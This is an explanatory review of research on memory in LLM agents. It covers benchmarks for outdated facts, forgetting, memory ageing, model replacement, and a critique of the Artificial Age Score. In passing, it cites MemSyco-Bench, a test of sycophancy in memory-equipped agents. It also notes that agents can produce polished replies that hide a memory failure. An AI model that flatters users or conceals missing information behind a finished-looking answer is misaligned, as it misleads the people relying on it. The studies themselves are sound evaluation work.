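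The first three are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.2. A-Mem and LangMem still did much better at remembering than GPT-5.2, which saw only as much of the history as fit in its context window. MemoBase was ahead of GPT-5.2 after a week, about level after a month and behind after a quarter. GPT-5.2 did comparatively well at recommending, probably because many suggestions are acceptable and recent conversations give clues to a user's tastes.

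A plain recall score would miss A-Mem's decline over time. Summed over the three kinds of question, its score for including valid facts barely changed, from 118.0 out of 300 after a week to 118.6 after a quarter, but the deduction for outdated facts grew from 9.1 to 37.9 points. The deduction also changed the ranking of systems. With one-month histories, MemoryOS beat Nemori by 112.8 to 105.4 on valid facts alone, but lost by 84.4 to 90.0 under FAMA.

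The main cause of error differed by task. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 mistakes on each task, taken from the best memory system for that task. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. Retrieving only some of the facts caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning.

The questions are different for each length of history, so the decline from a week to a quarter isn't a forgetting curve. The longer histories also contain more outdated facts that an answer could repeat. The simulated users are unusually active, averaging 155 sessions a week, or about 22 a day. Someone who uses an assistant twice a day would take more than two years to reach the 1,991 sessions in the quarter-long history.

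### Selective forgetting

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) presents MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that covers four abilities. One is "selective forgetting", the ability to revise, overwrite or remove information when new evidence contradicts it. Unlike forgetting in the usual sense, this is something a good memory should do.

Their test gives the system a long, numbered list of facts, one part at a time. Many facts appear twice, first in their true form and later in an invented, contradictory one. The instructions say that higher numbers are newer and that the newest fact counts. Some questions need a single fact, such as the country where a tool was created. Others need a chain of facts, such as where a person's spouse died. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the list:

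| Model | One fact, 6,000 tokens | One fact, 32,000 tokens | Chain of facts, 6,000 tokens | Chain of facts, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 61% | 80% | 14% |

o4-mini's scores on the short lists show that the task is solvable. On lists of about 262,000 tokens, the best system was GPT-5-mini with the list in its context window, at 78% for single facts and 28% for chains. Several memory systems made matters worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 45% on single facts using only its context window, but 28% with MemGPT, 18% with Mem0 and 7% with Zep.

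A system can get full marks on the test without deleting anything, by keeping both versions and always picking the higher number. A model that wrongly gives the older version of a fact may be drawing on its training instead of its memory, because that version is true in the real world. Murshed checked for this by asking the questions without the memory, and the two models still got 8.8% and 24.4% right.

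*STALE* (2026) found that models that can identify a fact as outdated don't always use the new one. In its 400 scenarios, a user's situation changes without the user saying that the old information is wrong. Questions based on the outdated fact were especially likely to mislead models. In the grocery example, a user who has raised their budget to $550 might ask how to divide "my $400 budget" over four weeks.

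### Higher accuracy with lost answers

Agents can also store lessons from their work, such as solved problems and procedures that succeeded. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, argue that final accuracy is a poor measure of such a memory. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, gives an agent a series of tasks, lets it update its memory after each one, and leaves the model's weights alone. It measures:

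- **Online accuracy**, the share of tasks that the agent gets right as they arrive. A related score, the peak-to-end drop, is the highest value of the running average minus its final value.
- **Hold-out accuracy**, the share of correct answers on separate tasks that never enter the memory.
- **Backward transfer**, the effect of later memory updates on earlier tasks.
- **Forgetting**, the loss of earlier tasks that the agent once got right.
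- **Efficiency**, the tokens and time that the agent uses.

Let A(i, s) be 1 if the agent gets task i right with its memory as it stood at step s, and 0 otherwise. After t further updates,

BWT(t) = average of [A(i, i + t) − A(i, i)]

F(t) = average of [highest A(i, s) from s = i to i + t, minus A(i, i + t)].

Suppose an agent gets 6 of 10 tasks right at first. After 50 more updates it gets 7 right, having gained three and lost two. Backward transfer is +10 points, but forgetting is 20 points.

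Memory raised online accuracy in most of the experiments. In tests with the model Qwen3-8B, however, forgetting generally increased with the number of later updates, and backward transfer did not grow steadily. Some gains did not carry over to new tasks. Agent Workflow Memory raised online accuracy on a test of software tools from 64.5% to 73.9%, but its hold-out accuracy was 65.0%, lower than the 67.8% achieved without memory. Even when an agent repeated a task immediately after storing its result, accuracy often improved by less than 5 points.

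The peak-to-end drop is harder to interpret. On simulated household chores, the method G-Memory raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.9%, but its running average had peaked at 87.5%. Each task in the average is new, so the average may have fallen only because the later chores were harder. On a set of programming problems, the method ExpeL ended at 86.4%, down 13.6 points from a peak of 100%, but a running average can be 100% only before the first mistake. To show that memory caused the drop, a tester would need the same curve for an agent without memory.

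Luck inflates this forgetting score, as it does other scores measured from a peak, and the effect is large here because each task is marked either right or wrong. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each task right on every attempt and its memory had no effect, the formula would still give 16 points of forgetting with two attempts per task and almost 20 with five. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of the increase over time could come from luck.

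### Different kinds of wrong answer

Two assistants with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a paper by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts memory errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In the psychology of memory, commission usually means recalling something that never happened, and distortion means recalling something real with the details changed. Mentioning a clothing budget the user never set would be commission, and turning a weekly budget into a monthly one would be distortion.

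The study's main finding concerns omission, where the model admitted that it could not find the information, and confabulation, where it made up an answer, sometimes even when the correct one was in its context window. Three people labeled the results for all 500 LongMemEval questions and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Better search can fix omission, but not confabulation when the model already has the right passage. The system in the study answered 24.9% of the questions correctly, so a stronger one might have a different mix of errors. Stronger systems still make mistakes with the right text, though. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o received only the relevant sessions and still got 13% of the questions wrong, or about 8% when it took notes on them before answering.

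Labeling a wrong answer also doesn't show where the error began. If an assistant wrongly gives $380 as the grocery budget, it may have saved the wrong figure, changed the right one during an update or misread a correct note. *HaluMem* (2025) therefore tests saving, updating and answering separately, and *MemOps* (2026) checks both whether a system makes each change to its memory and whether it later answers correctly.

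## Why does an agent get worse when its model has not changed?

An agent can get worse even if its model's weights stay the same, because its memory software keeps changing the text that reaches the model. AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, measures this decline and is designed to locate the step that caused it. The latest version, from November 2026, covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six GPT and Claude models. The first version, from May 2026, used different scenarios and models and mostly much shorter histories, so its figures can't be compared with those in the latest version.

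### Four kinds of loss

AgingBench consists of simulated conversations with planted facts, and questions about those facts at a series of checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's decline into compression, interference, revision and maintenance.

Compression is the loss of information when the software writes or rewrites its notes. In one history, the user mentions in session 4 that they are loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. A summary that a model rewrote after every session still contained the brand in session 30, but not in session 35. The measure is

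compression loss = 1 − (facts in memory at the last checkpoint / facts tested).

In interference, the memory still holds the fact, but similar material gets in the way. One user's library membership number is 46912, and later sessions mention the numbers of an uncle and a cousin. The measure is

interference loss = accuracy at the first checkpoint − accuracy at the last,

where each accuracy covers only the facts whose correct value is in memory at that checkpoint.

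Revision errors occur when something changes and the agent gives an old version. Over 200 sessions, one user's coworking space has 40 versions. The measure is

revision loss = changed items answered with a superseded version / changed items tested.

Maintenance loss comes from an operation on the system itself. In the experiments, a different model takes over the writing of the memory at session 30, while the original model goes on answering the questions. A control run uses the same history without the replacement. The measure is

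maintenance loss = (facts kept in the control run − facts kept after the replacement) / facts in memory at the first checkpoint.

Suppose the memory holds eight facts at the first checkpoint. If six remain at the end of the control run and four remain after the replacement, the maintenance loss is 2/8, or 25%. Without the control, the replacement would seem to have caused the loss of half the facts.

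### Histories with a known answer at every checkpoint

The scenarios represent a researcher's assistant, a lifestyle assistant, a project knowledge base, a software planner, a personal notebook, and an assistant for travel, shopping and email. A language model adapted conversations from LongMemEval to each scenario and removed personal details that could answer a test question. A program inserts the planted facts between the turns of these conversations.

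The program tracks the facts in a directed acyclic graph, a network whose arrows never lead back to their starting point. The graph records when the user states each fact, which value replaces it, which similar facts compete with it, and which facts a question needs. The program can use this record to compute the correct answer at any checkpoint. For the coworking space, the correct answer is ZenCubicle at session 8, WhimsyHaven at session 100 and OrbitHaven at session 200.

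Some questions need a single fact, while others need a chain of facts, the current version of something that changes, or a count. Each history also contains items that never change, and the questions about them take the same form. If an agent answers a question about the coworking space incorrectly but can still name the user's nutritionist, who has stayed the same, the length of the history alone can't explain the error.

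The main experiments use 50 sessions and ten checkpoints, the first at session 8. The user states all the single facts in the first eight sessions, so later losses are not due to new single facts being added. Each fact has 12 rivals, such as the uncle's library number, and six further mentions of the topic without a value. Each changing item has 24 versions, or about one every two sessions. Zhu and colleagues deliberately packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, so the results show how well systems cope with dense competing material but don't indicate how many weeks a real assistant would last.

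The agent has to answer with only a name or a number, though it may include up to two extra words, such as a title or a unit. A program does all the scoring without a language model. It compares the answer with the answer key and records whether a wrong answer names a rival or an old version, and whether the agent declined to answer.

To check the questions, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the whole history, and it answered 99.0% of them correctly. A separate audit flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The program wrongly rejected 0.26% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%.

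### Losing facts and losing track of them

Three of the ten systems put their entire memory into the model's context window. In the notebook system, the model adds, rewrites and deletes short notes after each session. Summarize rewrites a single summary after each session, and Consolidating keeps the latest session word for word and combines older ones into a summary. The other seven keep memory in a store and search it. The simplest, Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), saves every exchange word for word and retrieves the passages closest in meaning to a query. Most of the rest use a model to extract or organize notes before storing them.

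The table gives average losses in percent over 18 histories. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the second is for GPT-6 Luna. The same model maintains the memory and answers the questions, except in the last column, where the other model takes over the maintenance.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 76, 9 | 17, 3 | 50, 6 | −21, 18 |
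| Summarize | 88, 56 | 15, 21 | 56, 13 | −3, 24 |
| Consolidating | 88, 97 | 16, 17 | 19, 4 | 7, −1 |
| Naive RAG | 0, 0 | 37, 37 | 57, 54 | no model to replace |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0, 0 | 30, 27 | 70, 59 | 0, 0 |
| A-Mem | 0, 0 | 48, 36 | 72, 74 | 0, 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0, 0 | 35, 22 | 87, 85 | 0, 0 |
| LightMem | 22, 1 | 31, 23 | 65, 52 | 0, 0 |
| SimpleMem | 8, 0 | 29, 11 | 43, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Mem0 | 10, 8 | 29, 18 | 87, 35 | −1, 1 |

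The two summarizing systems lost most of their facts with either model. Most of the systems with a search step kept nearly all of them but often gave the wrong person's value or an old one. With GPT-6 Luna, MemoryOS had every tested fact in its store but gave an outdated version for 85% of the changing items, even though the agent's instructions tell it to use the most recent one.

The columns have to be read together. Consolidating has the lowest revision loss, at 4%, but this doesn't prove that it kept up with changes, because declining to answer doesn't count as a revision error. Its interference loss is also unreliable, because only 3% of its facts, about four of the 144 tested, survived with GPT-6 Luna.

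The compression measure also misses some errors, because it only checks whether the correct value appears somewhere in the memory. When GPT-4o-mini kept the notebook, it recorded VelvetEssence as a "preferred store" instead of a brand. By session 12 the notebook also contained a note that a neighbor had got hooked on MoonAura cosmetics, and the agent named MoonAura as the user's favorite. AgingBench counts this as interference because "VelvetEssence" was still in the notebook, but the failure began with a badly written note. Later, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

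GPT-6 Luna's summary lost the same brand because the software cut off the end of the text. The summary is limited to 2% of the history's word count, and the software truncates it if a second attempt is still too long. The line about VelvetEssence was 40% of the way through the summary in session 8 and 93% in session 30. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite was too long and lost between 159 and 630 words from the end. An unknown part of the 56% loss may therefore come from this cutoff rule, which an engineer could change, rather than from what the model left out.

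Other experiments also point to piecemeal updating as a cause. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, then had it write lessons from their correct solutions. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 53% by the tenth round when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds when it wrote them from all the solutions together. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop must have come from the way the model updated its lessons.

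### Locating the step that failed

Zhu and colleagues divide the work of a memory into writing, reading and utilization. Writing turns a conversation into stored notes, reading retrieves them, and utilization is what the model does with the retrieved text. To estimate how much each step contributes to the errors, they ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent works as it normally does.
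2. A perfect search returns everything relevant from the agent's own store.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations.

Suppose the agent scores 50%, 65% and 90%:

| Error | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 65 − 50 | 15 |
| Write | 90 − 65 | 25 |
| Utilization | 100 − 90 | 10 |

The three errors add up to the 50 points that the agent misses in normal use. The writing error is the largest, so better notes look like the most promising fix.

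The perfect search and the original passages both include the right answer and its rivals, without marking which is right. A fourth condition removes the rivals. If the agent then scored 97%, seven of the ten utilization points would come from confusing the answer with a rival, and three from other mistakes.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Later sessions mention that someone named Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When asked in session 50 which banking service the user's app integrates with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

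For Naive RAG, the search had returned a sentence about "it" integrating with StarlingBank, but not the one that identified "it" as CoinWatch. A perfect search supplied the missing sentence and corrected the answer, as it did for LightMem and MemoryOS. It did not help Mem0, which had stored the StarlingBank sentence without its subject and had no note connecting ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, or the two summarizing systems, which had dropped ZephyrBank altogether. These three systems answered correctly only when given the original conversation. With the notebook, the answer was correct from the start because the notes recorded which app belonged to whom.

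Naive RAG provides a built-in check on the method because it stores the conversations word for word. Its second and third conditions therefore contain the same passages, and its write error should be zero. Systems that place their whole memory in the context window have no search to replace, so Zhu and colleagues count a failure as a write error if the correct value is missing from the memory text, and as a read error if it is there but the agent missed it.

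The size of an error does not predict exactly how much a repair would gain, because the conditions always replace the search first. If a fact is missing from the notes and the agent's own search would have missed it anyway, the whole failure counts as a write error. In the worked example, an engineer who improved the notes but left the search alone could therefore gain less than 25 points. Zhu and colleagues treat the results as a guide to which step is worth repairing, not as proof of the cause.

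The standard conditions also make utilization look easier than it is, because the agent receives only relevant passages. Under these conditions, Mem0's utilization error was 2% at session 50. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the notes the agent had retrieved itself, the error was 4% at session 8 and 20% at session 50, so the growing clutter made correct evidence harder to use. Naive RAG's error at session 50 was 2% in both tests.

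*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy in agents with memory, reports that 61% to 62% of the errors in Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred after the system had retrieved the required memory. AgingBench reports few utilization errors, partly because the two benchmarks draw the line between reading and utilization differently. Naive RAG and LightMem had retrieved a passage containing ZephyrBank but answered StarlingBank. *MemSyco-Bench* would count these as failures after retrieval, while AgingBench counts them as read errors because more complete evidence corrected them.

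In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) found a similar contrast between types of memory using a different set of 48 artificial histories. The writing step accounted for about 80% of the accuracy lost with model-written notes, while retrieval accounted for 81% of the loss with searchable transcripts. This agreement makes it more likely that the pattern comes from the design of the memories rather than a quirk of AgingBench.

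All of these conditions require access to the memory store or the original conversations, which users of a commercial assistant may not have. *MemDerive* (2026) uses follow-up questions instead. If the assistant left a fact out of a longer calculation but can give it when asked directly, the problem is in gathering the facts. The problem is in storing, updating or finding the fact if the assistant can't give it at all.

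### Why a stronger model does not repair everything

The table shows how many of the single facts agents got right at session 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Notebook | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Naive RAG | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Consolidating | 7% | 2% | 8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs. When the whole history is in the context window, the model has to find the fact itself, so a better model finds it more often. In the notebook system, the model both writes and reads the notes. In Naive RAG, a separate search component, the same in every run, ranks the passages. A stronger model can phrase its searches better, but it cannot use a passage that the search never returns. Naive RAG was by far the best of the four with GPT-4o-mini, but fell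 well behind the notebook with GPT-6 Luna. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to choose its memory system again.

Consolidating complicates the conclusion, because the model does write the summaries, yet consolidating with GPT-6 Luna still lost 97% of the facts. The same model lost 9% when it kept a notebook, so it was evidently able to keep the facts. The difference must come from the procedure. Consolidating makes the model rewrite everything within a word budget, while the notebook's instructions set no limit. A stronger model therefore helps with a step only if the rules of that step allow it to do better.

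Zhang and colleagues saw similar limits when they let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 puzzles. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and ended at 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it started at 40%, rose to 58% and ended at 48%. The final memory still helped Sonnet 5, but both models would have done better with a smaller memory from earlier in the run.

Some questions stay hard even for a strong model that has all the information it needs. In 200-session histories, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for the current version of a changing item, the version before it, and the number of versions so far. With the whole history in the context window, as the number of versions rose from 6 to 30, accuracy fell from 94% to 83% on the current version, from 92% to 64% on the previous one, and from 92% to 6% on the count. With Naive RAG, accuracy on the count fell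 from 69% to zero. Accuracy on questions about things that never changed stayed at 96% or higher throughout, so the number of changes caused the decline, not the length of the history.

The user never states the count, so the agent has to work it out from every update. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such values in a structured form that the software updates after each change. For example, a program could add one to a counter each time the user revises a grocery budget, and the model would only have to read the total.

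### When a different model takes over the memory

The maintenance results depend on which model replaces which. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini took over the notebook that GPT-6 Luna had kept, the agent lost 18% of the facts in memory at the start, on top of those lost in the control run. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, the switch saved 21%. Companies usually replace a model with a better one, which helped in this experiment.

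The results vary a lot from one history to another. Treating the 18 histories as independent gives a standard error of about 6 points for the notebook's 18% and 12 points for the 24% loss with Summarize. The Summarize loss is therefore only about two standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is larger because the histories share some of their conversations.

Replacing the model made almost no difference to systems with a search step, probably because the new model adds entries without rewriting many old ones. Consolidating also changed little (−1%), but only because its summaries already had so few facts left that a new model could hardly remove any more.

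Goyal and Ray studied a different kind of replacement, in which a new model reads notes that an old one wrote. They used two small models, and accuracy came out as follows:

| Who wrote the notes | Llama-3.1-8B answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it switched to Qwen's notes, while Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it switched to Llama's. Averaging the two changes would give a figure near zero and hide Qwen's drop. Both models did about equally well with Qwen's notes and worse with Llama's, which suggests that the quality of the notes matters more than whether a model wrote them itself. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes contained 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 65%. This is a simpler reading than Goyal and Ray's, which describes the notes as closely tied to the model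 that wrote them.

When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, such as a project's deadline, changing the writer had almost no effect, and accuracy was 84% or higher. But the researchers had designed the fields to fit the test, and real conversations contain many things that no field covers.

Upgrading the search component can also do damage. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two versions of an embedding model may assign quite different numbers to the same text. Recomputing all the stored embeddings with a newer version raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Recomputing half of them raised it by only 5.0 points, and mixing old and new embeddings produced no error message because the lists had the same length.

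Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes after a model change. Rewriting them without the original conversations never brought accuracy to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the conversations available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping the conversations makes a repair possible but also means storing more private information for longer.

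Memory that isn't stored as text can also have this problem. *RPMem* (2026) stores memory as learned numbers, and a trained component controls how new sessions change them. After a switch from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 6 points lower with the old component than with one trained for the new model. After the reverse switch, it was 10 points lower.

A model can also pick up working habits from a history it inherits. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. A small Qwen model that inherited a larger one's history began to write more detailed searches and generally did better than it did with its own history. Larger models that inherited a small one's history generally did worse. This pattern remained when the two histories had the same successes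 and failures in every earlier session, so a record of past mistakes can't fully explain it.

Summarizing the history before the switch reduced the copying. Compared with keeping the full history, it raised the average score from 23.7% to 29.9% when the larger model took over, but lowered it from 28.6% to 14.7% when the smaller model did. The summaries may have removed useful facts as well as habits, so the experiment does not completely separate their effects.

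### Questions and tasks

People usually ask an assistant to do something and expect it to remember the details, so AgingBench has a second version of many questions, written as a task. Instead of asking "Who is my current nutritionist?", the user asks for an email to the nutritionist about changing a meal plan. The reply counts as correct only if it contains the right name, so a well-written email to the placeholder "[name]" fails. Before using a task, Zhu and colleagues checked that a model given all the relevant passages would include the name.

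Direct questions can understate failure because they specify what the agent should look for. When a task mentions the fact only in passing, the agent can produce something that looks finished without searching for it. Zhu and colleagues warn that a well-formed reply can hide the fact that the memory no longer supplies a value. In the grocery example, an assistant that answers "I don't know" when asked for the budget might still write a sensible-looking shopping list that costs $600.

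Other benchmarks that require action give similar results. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), agents must fill in a tool's settings from memory. Even strong systems most often failed because they did not retrieve the evidence, since the requests only hinted at what was needed. In stronger systems, a larger share of errors came from retrieving the evidence but not using it. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in 18 interactive environments that changed over time. Agents benefited from their notes but struggled to keep them current, and they sometimes failed at a request even when the notes were correct.

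AgingBench's direct questions may exaggerate how often agents give rival or superseded answers, because the instructions allow only a name or a number, without any explanation, and do not mention the option of saying "I don't know". In an ordinary chat, an assistant that finds two library numbers could give both or ask which one the user means. Agents did sometimes decline anyway. After GPT-6 Luna's summary lost VelvetEssence, the agent answered "Not specified" at two checkpoints, named another brand at the next, and declined again at the last.

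Nobody has yet shown that these declines appear at the same rate in everyday use, and Zhu and colleagues name this as the main open question. AgingBench's *Docs*, written for the first version, describe a tool that reads the logs of working agents, groups similar requests, and compares how the agent handled the first and last request in each group. Real logs rarely include the correct answers, so a difference could mean that the agent forgot something or that it learned a better way to do the job.

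## Can one number state how old a system's memory is?

AgingBench reports four kinds of loss for each agent. In October 2025, before AgingBench appeared, Yaman Kayadibi proposed a single number, the Artificial Age Score. Testers need only the system's answers to compute it, so they could apply it to a commercial assistant without access to its weights or notes. A score of zero means a "young" memory, and the score rises as recall gets worse.

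### Recall, weight and repetition

The tester divides the test into items, such as single facts or kinds of question, and needs three numbers for each one:

- recall x, between 0 and 1, which is how well the system answers
- weight w, which is how much the item counts, with all the weights adding up to 1
- redundancy R, between 0 and 1, which is how repetitive the answers are.

The score is

AAS = Σ w (1 − R) φ(x), with φ(x) = log₂[(1 + ε) / (x + ε)].

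The smoothing term ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty φ finite when recall is zero. The penalty is 0 points for perfect recall, about 1 for a recall of one half, and about 2 for a recall of one quarter. If x were the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, φ would nearly equal the negative log-likelihood, in bits instead of nats.

Redundancy comes from information theory:

R = 1 − H / log₂ n,

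where n is the number of possible answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how varied the system's answers are. A system that always gives the same answer has an R of 1. A system that gives all n answers equally often has an R of 0.

Suppose an assistant always gives the right grocery budget but gives the right travel budget in only a quarter of attempts. With equal weights and no redundancy, its score is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

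Yaman Kayadibi proves three theorems about the score. It is always finite, and regrouping the items doesn't change it. It lies between zero and log₂[(1 + ε)/ε]. If everything else stays fixed, it never rises when recall or redundancy goes up, and it never falls when an item's weight goes up. But weights that add up to 1 can't change one at a time, so moving weight from one item to another raises the score only if the second item has the larger penalty.

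The theorems are correct, but they are about the formula's arithmetic and are not evidence that the result measures age. The ordinary miss rate is also finite, bounded and lower when recall is better.

### Twenty fresh chats and one long one

Yaman Kayadibi tried the score on ChatGPT-5.0 over 25 days. Kayadibi started a fresh chat for every session in the first ten days, took a five-day break, and then used one continuous chat for the last ten days. Each testing day had two sessions, at about 2 p.m. and 10 p.m., one in English and one in Turkish, and the order of the languages alternated.

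At the start of each phase, Yaman Kayadibi told ChatGPT to answer "Monday" whenever asked what day it was, and to give the experiment number, counting from 1. Each session then consisted of one question that asked for both the day and the number.

| | 20 fresh chats | 20 sessions in one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday right | 20 | 20 |
| Experiment number right | 1 | 20 |
| Mean score, weekday | 0 | 0 |
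| Mean score, experiment number | 18.9 | 0 |

In the continuous chat, ChatGPT answered Turkish questions with "Pazartesi", Turkish for Monday. In the fresh chats it sometimes answered "Monday", which still counted as right. Yaman Kayadibi interprets the jump from 0 to 18.9 as an aging-like pattern that appears when a chat loses its history.

### What the 18.9 is made of

Every answer in the experiment was either right or wrong, so x was always 1 or 0. A right answer adds nothing, and a wrong one adds the maximum penalty, which is 19.93 when ε is one millionth. Nineteen of the 20 answers were wrong, so the mean is 19/20 × 19.93 = 18.9. This is the 95% miss rate multiplied by a constant that depends only on ε. When ε is one thousandth, the maximum penalty is 9.97 and the same 20 answers score 9.5.

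The score of 18.9 also depends on putting all the weight on the experiment number. Giving half the weight to the weekday would cut the score to 9.5. Averaging the 20 answers into a recall of 0.05 before applying the penalty would give 4.3.

Changing ε can even reverse a ranking. Here are two imaginary memories, each tested many times on ten equally weighted facts, with recall averaged separately for each fact and no redundancy:

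| Memory | Average recall | Score, ε = one millionth | Score, ε = one thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine facts always right, one always wrong | 90% | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Each fact right in 40% of attempts | 40% | 1.32 | 1.32 |

With the smaller ε, the memory that is right 90% of the time counts as older than the one that is right 40% of the time. A tester might have good reasons to penalize a complete loss heavily, but those reasons should then determine the size of the penalty. In this formula, the size depends on ε, which is included to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

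Redundancy causes a different problem. The factor 1 − R shrinks the penalty for repetitive answers, on the grounds that repeated output contains less information. These are the scores for three imaginary systems that have to count from 1 to 20:

| Answers over 20 sessions | Number right | R | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A different wrong number every time | 0 | 0 | 19.9 |

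The system stuck on 1 gets the same perfect score as the one that counts correctly. Yaman Kayadibi recognizes that repetition can hide bad recall and advises testers who measure R to report it next to the score.

The ChatGPT experiment did not measure redundancy (R). All of its scores assume that R is zero, so each is the highest the score could be. It is unclear how much lower the true scores would be, because the article describes the wrong answers as having low repetition in one place and high repetition in others. It also reports that the experiment number never advanced past its initial value. If ChatGPT answered "1" in all 20 fresh chats, R would be 1 and the mean score would drop from 18.9 to zero, the same as in the continuous chat. The difference between the two phases would then exist only because the calculation left out redundancy.

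### Did anything age?

If memory aging means a decline in recall over a period of use, the fresh chats show very little of it. ChatGPT gave the right number in the first session and a wrong one in the second, about eight hours later. It kept getting it wrong for the rest of the ten days, so its recall did not decline gradually.

A more basic problem is that a fresh chat starts with an empty context window, so the model has no count of earlier sessions to forget unless other software supplies one. In the continuous chat, the previous answer was always in the window, and the model only had to add one. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having a conversation's history. Running all the sessions in a single afternoon would probably have given the same result.

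The weekday half of the experiment is harder to explain. Yaman Kayadibi treats the weekday as a test of semantic memory, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for stable general knowledge, and the experiment number as a test of episodic memory, or memory for particular events. Kayadibi suggests that semantic knowledge can stay in a model's parameters when a chat ends. But the rule about Monday was made up for the experiment, so ChatGPT could not have learned it in training. Giving the real weekday would not have worked either, because only two of the ten days were Mondays.

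Something must have carried the rule into the fresh chats. ChatGPT may have saved it as a note about the user, or Yaman Kayadibi may have repeated the instruction each time. The article counts only one opening instruction per phase, but also mentions keeping the instruction fixed across all sessions. It doesn't mention ChatGPT's setting for memory between chats.

Either explanation would also account for the experiment number. A chat with the rule but no record of earlier sessions would include the statement that experiments start from number 1, so "Monday, experiment 1" would be a sensible answer every time. If ChatGPT had saved the rule as a note but not the running count, that would be a real memory failure, but it would be an error in writing the memory and would have been complete by the first evening.

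A few control runs could settle this. Yaman Kayadibi could have asked the question with ChatGPT's memory switched off, or in an account that had never received the rule. Another control would begin each new chat with the last experiment number. If ChatGPT then counted correctly, the lack of that number would explain the earlier errors.

Yaman Kayadibi dates the sessions to August and September 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Kayadibi probably meant 2025, but the journal article, submitted in October 2025 and published in March 2026, still has 2024. The year matters because it determines which model and memory features ChatGPT offered.

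Yaman Kayadibi acknowledges that the experiment covered two simple tasks, two languages, one product and 25 days, and that the score would need new validation for any other system. Kayadibi also states that the score describes outputs without identifying their cause, and that fixed answer templates or safety rules could produce similar patterns. Kayadibi still calls the score a "task-independent diagnostic tool", but an experiment with two tasks cannot establish that the score works independently of the task.

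Describing AI systems by age had caused confusion before. BMJ Group describes a study that gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test that doctors use to screen for dementia. The "older" chatbots scored lower, and one account of the study concluded that AI systems decline over time. Language Log's *Age against the machine* objected that "older" meant only that a version was released earlier. A model released in 2022 can perform worse than one released in 2024 without having declined since its release.

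### Philosophical rules as code

Yaman Kayadibi's December 2025 follow-up, *A Monad-Based Clause Architecture for Artificial Age Score (AAS)*, builds a larger system on the score. It turns 20 propositions from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714) into short Python functions. The *Monadology* describes monads, the simple substances that Leibniz believed make up the world. In the code, each monad becomes a "channel" with its own recall, redundancy and weight.

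Some of the functions check the score, and others add penalties. One penalty applies when a memory supports two contradictory statements. If recall is 0.8 for a statement and 0.6 for its opposite, the basic score is 1.06 and the penalty adds 1.15. A penalty like this could be useful for an assistant whose notes give the current grocery budget as both $400 and $550. But the software would have to check the dates first, because $400 for January and $550 for April may both be correct.

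All the recall values are invented, and the paper doesn't test any AI model. Yaman Kayadibi leaves such tests to future work and suggests attention heads, neurons or memory slots as possible channels. The examples show that the code runs and the formulas behave as designed, but not that the formulas describe a real memory.

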